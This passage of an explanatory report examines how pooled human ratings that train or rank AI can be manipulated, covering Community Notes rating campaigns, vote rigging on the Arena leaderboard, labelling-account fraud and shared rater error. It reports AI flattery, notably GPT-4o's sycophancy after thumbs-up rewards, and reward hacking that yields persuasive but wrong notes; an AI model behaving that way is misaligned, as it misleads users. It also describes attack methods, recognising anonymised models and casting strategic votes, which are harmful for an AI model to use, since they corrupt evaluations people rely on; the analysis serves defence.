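Both studies make simplifications that could mislead. Truong and colleagues assume that hostile raters can tell exactly which notes are good enough to publish, which real people could not do. But they also simulate honest raters with the same formula the algorithm uses, which puts political opinion on a single scale, and real disagreements are likely to be harder to model. Selvam and colleagues use real ratings but have no independent measure of quality. They label notes "lower quality" if they have low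 scores, and some of these may have been accurate notes that one side disliked.

Of the omitted safeguards, looking for accounts that act together should work best against a group that targets many notes, while the solicited-rating check helps only against attacks that promote notes. Neither study therefore shows what share of attacks would succeed against all the safeguards X now uses.

### Whether displayed notes keep their status

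*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost helpful status and disappeared. Notes about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers.

Chuai and colleagues examined the four hours before and after each note first appeared. Ratings came in 39% faster once the note was public. For notes that later disappeared, the rate rose by 90%, compared with 17% for notes that lasted. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more positive, while those who usually disagreed, who supplied only about 8% of the ratings, became more negative.

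When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with the author, the scores of the vanished notes rose most. They conclude that polarised rating plays a substantial part in the disappearances. But removing people because they usually disagreed with the author would probably raise the scores of notes they disliked. A bridging algorithm is also meant to take their ratings into account, and some of them may have spotted real faults.

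Chance could also explain some of the losses. Suppose 70% of contributors on each side would find a note helpful, slightly less than the 74% it needs. Ignoring the penalty, the note would have about a 42% chance of exceeding the threshold after 20 ratings, but only about a 3% chance after 500. X would sometimes show the note early and withdraw it later, even though nobody had changed their mind or tried to manipulate the result. X now has a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings, which should reduce such reversals.

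Some campaigns do try to remove notes, including through the appeals to Telegram subscribers that Columbia Journalism Review reported. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate coordinated manipulation from individual bias or ordinary partisan disagreement. The 30.2% figure therefore measures instability, and manipulation could account for a small or large share of it.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advises Meta to exclude countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks from its version of Community Notes, because the system depends on diverse and independent contributors who rate in good faith.

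### From note ratings to AI writers

Note ratings now influence AI models as well as readers. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a training method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The developer would combine these predictions into an expected quality score and train the model that writes notes to raise it. The reward would favour notes that people on both sides are likely to accept over notes that please the average rater.

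Li and colleagues warned that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To prevent this, they suggested rewarding some experimentation as well as high scores. They also wanted platforms to verify that each rater is a different person and to limit the influence of accounts that act together.

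X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025 but left the rating to people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts over the first seven months. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Raters who disliked an AI note most often said it was unnecessary. For example, one note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke.

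That comparison favours the AI writers, because they choose from posts that users have already flagged as misleading, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. Their AI system, which used web searches and detailed instructions, wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and the advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, especially the right. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones.

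The AI notes usually arrived later and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, so the penalty lowered their scores more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. A note's score can therefore depend on when it arrives, which matters to a developer who wants to use the scores as a reward.

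AI writers soon became more productive. Indicator reported that eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to the Community Notes team itself, now at SpaceXAI. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) reports that it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

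One of the two models that write its notes is CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say the training used information about what people had previously found helpful, so the main idea of the 2025 proposal is now in use. Past ratings affect the rest of the system too:

- A model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and the system skips many of the others.
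- Another model, also trained on Community Notes data, rejects drafts that are unlikely to succeed.
- A separate check compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures.
- Once a note has at least three ratings, a further model can delete it if failure looks likely enough.

X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit a day, based on its recent rate of helpful notes. This rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with 22 helpful notes and two unhelpful ones out of 100 has a rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. If ten of the helpful notes lost that status, the rate would fall to 10% and the limit to 50.

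These studies judge AI notes by the ratings they receive, so they can't show how often raters approve a false one. Miller and colleagues cite some evidence from before AI writers arrived, a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. But a model trained to win approval may learn to make errors that raters miss, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

### What a manipulated score would teach

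A campaign that promotes bad notes would teach a writing model to write more of them. If all the support came from one side, the bridging algorithm would attribute most of it to viewpoint, and a reward based on predicted quality should do the same. But if the accounts had varied histories, the reward model would learn that people on both sides liked the notes. It could then give high scores to similar notes on subjects the campaign had never targeted, much as InstructGPT's hedging seems to have spread.

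Suppression might have a larger effect, because a bridging reward gives each side a near-veto. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write a plain correction of a politician's claim or a vague one, and honest raters would give them quality scores of 0.45 and 0.30. In the ideal solution from earlier, with an optimisation strength of 10, the trained model would write the plain correction about 82% of the time. If a campaign lowered the plain correction's score to 0.25, that share would fall to 38%. The model would learn to be vague about this politician, although most people on both sides preferred the plain version.

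The model might also stop writing such notes. The Community Writer predicts whether a post will get a helpful note partly from what happened to earlier notes on the same author's posts. If a group repeatedly blocks notes on one politician's posts, the prediction for that politician's next post should fall, and the system may skip that post. It would then collect no ratings that could correct the prediction. A developer who looked only at the success rate of submitted notes might see an improvement, because the system would no longer submit the notes the group was blocking.

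The model that deletes notes could hide the damage in another way. Its inputs include separate counts of ratings from the left, centre and right, which should help it detect one-sided opposition. But it was trained on the final status of past notes, including any that a campaign had suppressed. If it deletes a new note after three hostile ratings, contributors who would have supported the note never see it.

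Human writers provide some protection, because they can add a note to any post. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no proposed AI note. The model that chooses posts also learns from human notes, so a successful one about the politician would push its predictions back up. That note would first have to be rated helpful despite the same group of hostile raters.

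## Vote manipulation on chatbot leaderboards

Arena, the public site for comparing chatbots, has no bridging rule like the one Community Notes uses to discount support that comes from only one side. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal affect the ranking.

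The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Arena makes money by using visitors' feedback to analyze AI models and selling the analyses to the models' developers.

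Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose there are only two models, Robin and Cedar, and Robin has won 520 of 1,000 votes. Robin's rating is then higher by 400 × log₁₀(520/480), or about 14 points. If someone adds 50 false votes for Cedar, Cedar leads by 530 votes to 520 and its rating is about 3 points higher. With hundreds of models, Arena finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

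The votes also affect which models people can use. Developers test unreleased models on the site under code names, which LMArena said helps them "learn about what to release publicly". LMArena also shares conversations with them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such data could help. As the share of this data in a model's training examples increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that the data help with the kind of prompt LMArena's visitors write, but it doesn't measure how far the model would have risen on the leaderboard.

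### Recognising an unnamed model

Hiding models' names protects a vote only if voters can't recognise a model from its answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple program to identify a chosen model by the words it used. On suitable prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Voters write their own prompts, so they can choose prompts for which they already have sample answers. Developers can identify their own models even more easily, by searching their records for the answer.

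Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers and tried the attack on an offline copy of about 1.7 million past votes. Their simulated attacker voted for the target model when the program recognised it and otherwise did not vote. They assumed the program had a 5% error rate.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
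| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Most of the prompts produced no vote, because the site rarely picked the target. The 696 votes in the first row were 0.04% of all votes on the site but equaled 3.5% of the roughly 20,000 votes the target already had. As with preference labels, a bloc's share of the votes on its target matters more than its share of the whole pool.

### Votes on other pairs

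An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by also voting when the target is absent. Suppose a third model, Tulip, has split 1,000 votes evenly with Cedar and has never been compared with Robin. Tulip's rating equals Cedar's, so it starts 14 points behind Robin. The 50 false votes for Cedar over Robin put Robin 3 points below both Cedar and Tulip, although none of those votes involved Tulip.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 new battles, rigging votes only in those that included the target model raised it by about four places on average, while rigging votes in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the target appeared in none of the new battles, it rose by five or six places.

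The abstract of Min and colleagues' paper states that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank. This presumably refers to small rises, since their main tests used 20,000. The figure isn't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 696 votes, because Min and colleagues count every battle, while Huang and colleagues count only those in which the attacker recognised the target.

An attacker can use every battle only by recognising every model. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models, in which a program had to identify the models and other people also voted. Their better method raised the target model by about five places on average.

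Rankings can be fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined the effect of removing a few carefully chosen votes. According to The Decoder, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. On MT-bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, it took 2.74%. These figures partly reflect how close the top models are, and an attacker can add votes but can't delete other people's.

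### What defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the target. Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and it was adding logins and more bot checks.

Logins and per-account limits force an attacker to obtain many accounts. If each account could send 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts in the table would require 450 accounts. These would cost $1,350 at $3 per phone number, the price Selvam and colleagues assumed for Community Notes.

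Rejecting repeated prompts could cost an attacker much more, because every new prompt requires new sample answers. Huang and colleagues put the cost of these answers at about $2.20 per prompt. The total would be about $99,000 if all 45,000 attempts needed different prompts, but about $1,500 if only the 696 votes did. The rule is therefore much stronger if the site also counts repeats among prompts that did not lead to a vote.

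The site can also look for people whose votes differ from other visitors' votes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who votes by them stands out. Larger alterations would catch more attackers but make the public ranking less accurate.

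Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to past ratings. Their attack still raised the target model by six or seven places. The filter would also distort results from honest votes, because a model that would otherwise win 25% of its votes against a stronger opponent would appear to win none.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records stricter vote filtering since these studies. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that ask models to identify themselves, which removes less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

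Simulations on past votes show how far the ratings would move if the site accepted a given set of false votes, but not how many it would accept. If the live filters caught nine in ten false votes, an attacker would need to cast ten times as many. The researchers deliberately did not attack the live leaderboard, so the combined strength of its defences is unknown. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because careful attackers would look like ordinary visitors.

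Larger leaderboards also take more votes to manipulate. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes and found that fewer than 2,000 strategic votes could raise many models by two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to dataset size. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a similar rise there might take up to 100,000. Models on a leaderboard also keep collecting honest votes that counteract the false ones, whereas an invented animal attracts none. Arena's code and search leaderboards are much smaller and should be easier to manipulate.

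### Changing ranks with honest votes

People can also promote a model by choosing what to ask. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real battles in the language where each model ranked highest. Extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Some models changed rank after only 500 extra battles.

The added votes were all honest judgments, so a filter for false votes would not catch them. The site might notice a surge of Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content worked almost as well and would be harder to spot. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight. But a few hundred votes might then decide the result for a rare language and have a large effect on the overall ranking.

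A developer could also change the rankings by submitting extra models. Suppose Robin beats Tulip 55% of the time, Tulip beats Cedar 70% of the time, and Robin beats Cedar 62% of the time. If every pair receives the same number of votes, Robin wins 58.5% of its votes and Tulip 57.5%, so Robin ranks higher. If someone adds an exact copy of Cedar, Tulip's share rises to 61.7% and Robin's only to 59.7%, so Tulip ranks higher.

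Tulip now ranks above Robin because it does better than Robin against Cedar, and the copy of Cedar makes those results count twice. The order can change this way only because real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly.

In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised target models by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain to eight places but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

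### Testing many versions and publishing the best

In early 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the period before Meta released Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between.

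Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 identical models with that much noise, the best score would be about 22 points above the models' true score on average.

The part of the gain that comes from luck fades as new votes arrive after release. Arena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to its size, because their paper gives the gain both as about 100 points from ten versions and as about 50 points from 20. Arena also points out that the simulation's result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

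New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap could be luck, but if the higher-scoring version suits voters' tastes better, it will keep its lead as new votes come in.

This problem became public with Meta's Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the publicly available version to its site.

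Both sides have a stake in the wider dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks. Arena says that any developer may test several versions and that it helped Cohere test nine in 2025.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions anonymously and receive the results privately. If one of these versions is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a firm limit on the number of versions tested at once, such as three. The rules do neither, so new votes are the main protection against lucky scores.

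### Length, style and flattery

Voters may also share a preference for answers that look impressive. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, added four measures of style to the rating formula: an answer's length and how many headings, bold phrases and lists it contains. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one gives longer answers and wins 60% of the votes between them. The ordinary formula would put it 70 points ahead. If answers that much longer win 60% of the time across the site, the new formula attributes the 70 points to length and rates the models equally.

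Arena reported that the ranking changed after this correction. But the correction can go too far, since the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better. It also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure, and their effects vary. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default on the search leaderboard, where style affected votes differently.

Arena found two more biases in 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

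Flattery is harder to correct for than position bias. If a site places answers at random, the left one should win about half the time, so any excess is a bias. No similar baseline exists for how often an answer should agree with the user, because users are often right. Arena's voters also write the prompts they judge, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that the preference for agreement is strongest in that situation.

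Arena's operators consider it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, according to The Decoder. That is reasonable for questions of taste, such as which of two poems is more enjoyable. But a model version that wins votes by confirming a popular medical mistake would also rise in the ranking, and its developer might choose it for release.

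## Reported cases in deployed systems and labelling work

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, and withdrew it within days because it flattered them. On Thursday, April 24, the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The new model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

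### How thumbs-up clicks contributed

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its second post about the incident, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

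Two changes that are each too small to make flattery outscore a correction could do so together. Suppose the correction originally scored 0.5 points more than flattery, and each change reduced its lead by 0.3. Either change alone would leave the correction ahead by 0.2, but both together would put flattery ahead by 0.1. Strong optimisation could then make flattery much more common.

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who is furious with her sister may give a thumbs-up to a response that takes her side, and that rating will already be in the data if she regrets the quarrel a week later.

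Of the cases described here, this is the only one in which a developer linked pooled judgments to a change in a trained model. The change is well established, but its cause is less certain. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes training the same model without the extra reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. OpenAI also thought that memory had sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Users rewarded the same kind of response without coordinating, because they enjoyed it, and training can amplify a small shared preference of this kind.

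### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had checked the new model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
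| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process | None |

The user trial relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If people favour flattery when giving training feedback, they will probably favour it in a trial too, and a larger trial would only have measured that preference more precisely. The expert testers were the most likely to catch the problem, because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles instead of reporting what they enjoyed. But they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

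Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it could not measure them and user trials looked good. This lets a few experts overrule a large pool of users, which is useful when the users share an error. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do, but they could reveal more in written comments than with a thumbs-up.

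OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with the woman who regrets her quarrel, but not with someone who never discovers that a flattering answer was wrong. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up clicks. It still considers this kind of feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Five accounts in a British election

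Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 British election, five X accounts tried to remove corrective notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They marked down 97% of those notes. They also wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

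The identical wording is better evidence of coordination than the ratings, because five loyal Conservatives acting separately might also have marked down nearly every note. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not respond to its questions before publication.

Notes on the 84 posts disappeared more often than usual. That may be partly because notes about politics and notes on prominent accounts were more likely to disappear in general, as Chuai and colleagues found. Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments were sometimes right and that the group did not always succeed. Still, five accounts could have made a difference, because a note needs support from both sides and few right-leaning people may have rated it.

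The immediate victims were readers. X later trained models on Community Notes data that might have included the five accounts' ratings, though this is not documented. A similar campaign would have more opportunity to influence a model now. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six AI writers run by X dominate Community Notes.

### Paid accounts that change hands

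A developer who pays for labels can choose which rater sees which response, but this protects the pooled feedback only if the developer knows who is using each account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of a black market in labelling accounts. Most of the trade involved Outlier, a platform that belongs to the data company Scale AI and pays people to train other companies' models. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so people in Kenya or India buy American and European accounts, or work under an owner's account and split the pay.

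One reporter posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for his personal details and began opening an Outlier account in his name, through an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The man said he prepared ten such accounts a day, but people in this market are unreliable sources. Another seller took $100 from the reporter, demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

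A second reporter offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, and six people in Kenya discussed the offer with him. One said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany also thought the company had become stricter. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts promptly. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the person who signs up also does the work.

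These workers wanted wages and showed no interest in changing what a model learned, but account sharing makes a pool look more independent than it is. If a developer collects three labels for each response and one person controls all three accounts, the labels can agree perfectly while reflecting only that person's opinion.

A labeller's location can matter too. A mathematician in Nairobi who uses an Italian account can check a proof as well as anyone in Italy, but if the developer wants to know which jokes Italians find offensive, her labels will be misleading even if she answers honestly.

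Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a report by the magazine Inc., which had obtained internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google. Scale was supposed to staff the project with experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager said that 800 spammers once joined their team at the same time. Some spammers returned after Scale removed them by disguising their location.

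Text from one chatbot can contain the same mistake hundreds of times, whereas gibberish from hundreds of people acts mostly as random error. Google may not have received either kind of text. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the work. Landymore wonders whether bad data made Google's AI search summaries worse, but offers no evidence that it did.

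Scale managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation. The exposed files included instruction manuals. If any manual was editable, an outsider could have changed one sentence and shifted the judgments of everyone who followed it, without controlling any labelling accounts.

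### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Labellers who secretly ask the same chatbot can also make the same error. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and check their work for AI use, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026). A New Scientist investigation found many paid trainers breaking company rules in this way, according to an Albanian news report, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026).

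Two labellers who ask ChatGPT which of two responses is better will often get the same answer, even if they have never been in contact. If the responses come from a newer version of ChatGPT, their labels will also train the newer version towards the older one's preferences. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats a chatbot's answer as a signal that takes little effort to obtain and is highly correlated between workers. Peer prediction can detect workers who cheat in simple ways, but detecting those who form their own opinion before deciding whether to cheat may require many questions with known answers.

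Estimates of how often crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in research studies through Prolific. They matched these conversations to 712,930 submissions the participants made between December 2022 and February 2026.

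| What Sehgal and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who had used ChatGPT's help at least once | 68.4% |
| Submissions made with its help | 1.0% |
| Share of assisted submissions from the 21 heaviest users | 64.1% |
| Assisted submissions that included an attitude, preference or other personal response | 55.1% |
| Assisted submissions that included a choice, rating or exact answer | 52.6% |
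| Assisted submissions approved for payment | 99.6% |

The two studies are compatible, because chatbots are better suited to summarising text than to the tasks in most research studies. In a majority vote among raters who are right 60% of the time, a rate of 1% is far below the one-in-six threshold for harmful copying, while a rate of a third or more is well above it.

The 1% is also an average over more than 127,000 studies, and a single labelling project could have a much higher rate. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in studies that paid more or took longer, so it may be more common in AI training work if that pays better than ordinary surveys. They saw only ChatGPT conversations and could have missed the use of other AI services, since about three-quarters of the people who donated their histories used another one more than once a month. However, they studied only weekly ChatGPT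 users, who probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

Removing the 21 heaviest users would have reduced the rate from 1% to 0.4%, but a platform would first have to identify them. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, and a preference label is a choice between fixed options, with no writing style to analyse. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that researchers elsewhere have reduced chatbot use, but not ended it, by blocking copy and paste, displaying questions as images and telling workers not to use AI.

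Workers also risk little by using AI. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI and had decided whether to pay, and the researchers running those studies paid for all 60. These were research studies rather than commercial labelling, so the results cannot show whether chatbot answers have altered a trained model.

### Why poisoned preference data could stay secret

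The best-known coordinated attack on a chatbot targeted Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and which wrote in the style of an American teenager. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after users had induced it to post racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the messages repeated what a user had told Tay to say. The users manipulated Tay with messages rather than preference labels, so they did not have to outvote anyone. In preference training, false votes compete with honest ones and have no effect until the developer trains the model on them.

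None of the cases described here is a confirmed, coordinated attempt to poison a major developer's preference data. This is only weak evidence that such attempts don't happen, because the data are private. Outsiders can search the public Community Notes ratings for accounts that act together, but they can't search ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks or a contractor's labels. Much of what the public knows about labelling work comes from leaks, including the documents behind the Inc. report. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), also based on leaked documents, reported that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

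A developer might not notice an attack. The false votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiment barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. A company that did notice might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or copycat attacks.

If developers noticed one attack in five and publicly reported a quarter of those, only 5% of attacks would become public. Someone who initially put the chance that a particular company had suffered an attack at 50% should then lower that estimate only to about 49% after seeing no report. If 90% of attacks became public, the lack of a report would lower the estimate to about 9%.

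Leaks are unlikely to fill this gap, because labellers and their managers can see fake accounts and chatbot text in their own projects but not a few hundred false votes among millions of clicks from ordinary users.

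## How to test a pool of raters for shared error

Two raters who agree may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. A developer can find out by giving them comparisons whose right answers it already knows. Suppose each rater gets 20% of these items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the items (0.2 × 0.2), but the developer finds that both are wrong on 12%. The correlation between their errors is then

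r = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.5

The numerator is how much more often the two raters err together than they would by chance, and the denominator is what that excess would be if they always erred together. Ten raters like these are worth about 1.8 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of raters.

The correlation also makes the raters look more trustworthy. With two responses to choose from, they agree on 84% of items, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. But when they agree, they are right only 86% of the time, compared with 94% for independent raters. If a developer kept only the labels both raters agreed on, it would keep more labels than with independent raters, but the share of wrong labels would be more than twice as high.

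Most measurements of this effect come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs. They were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

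*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same correlation in models that compared chatbot responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it in a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
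| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten human labels per item (Kohli) | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |

The human figures probably make people look more independent than they are. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from all the answers to an item instead of following particular people, so the estimate includes errors shared because an item was hard, but not errors shared because some raters had friends, employers or videos in common. The majority answer of the same 100 people also served as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who label data for RLHF, the raters who matter most here.

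Ignoring correlation between raters can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues took samples of 100 pairs of responses, each judged by ten models. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. These pairs came from one category of a public test set, and in two other categories, including mathematics, the two tests nearly always agreed. Counting each pair once requires no extra labels.

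### Items with known answers

Known-answer items can expose a shared error whatever its cause, but the developer needs enough of them. With 50 items, the two raters in the opening example would share, on average, two errors if they were independent and six if they were not, which is a small difference to rely on. With 200 items, the averages would be eight and 24. Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200 items.

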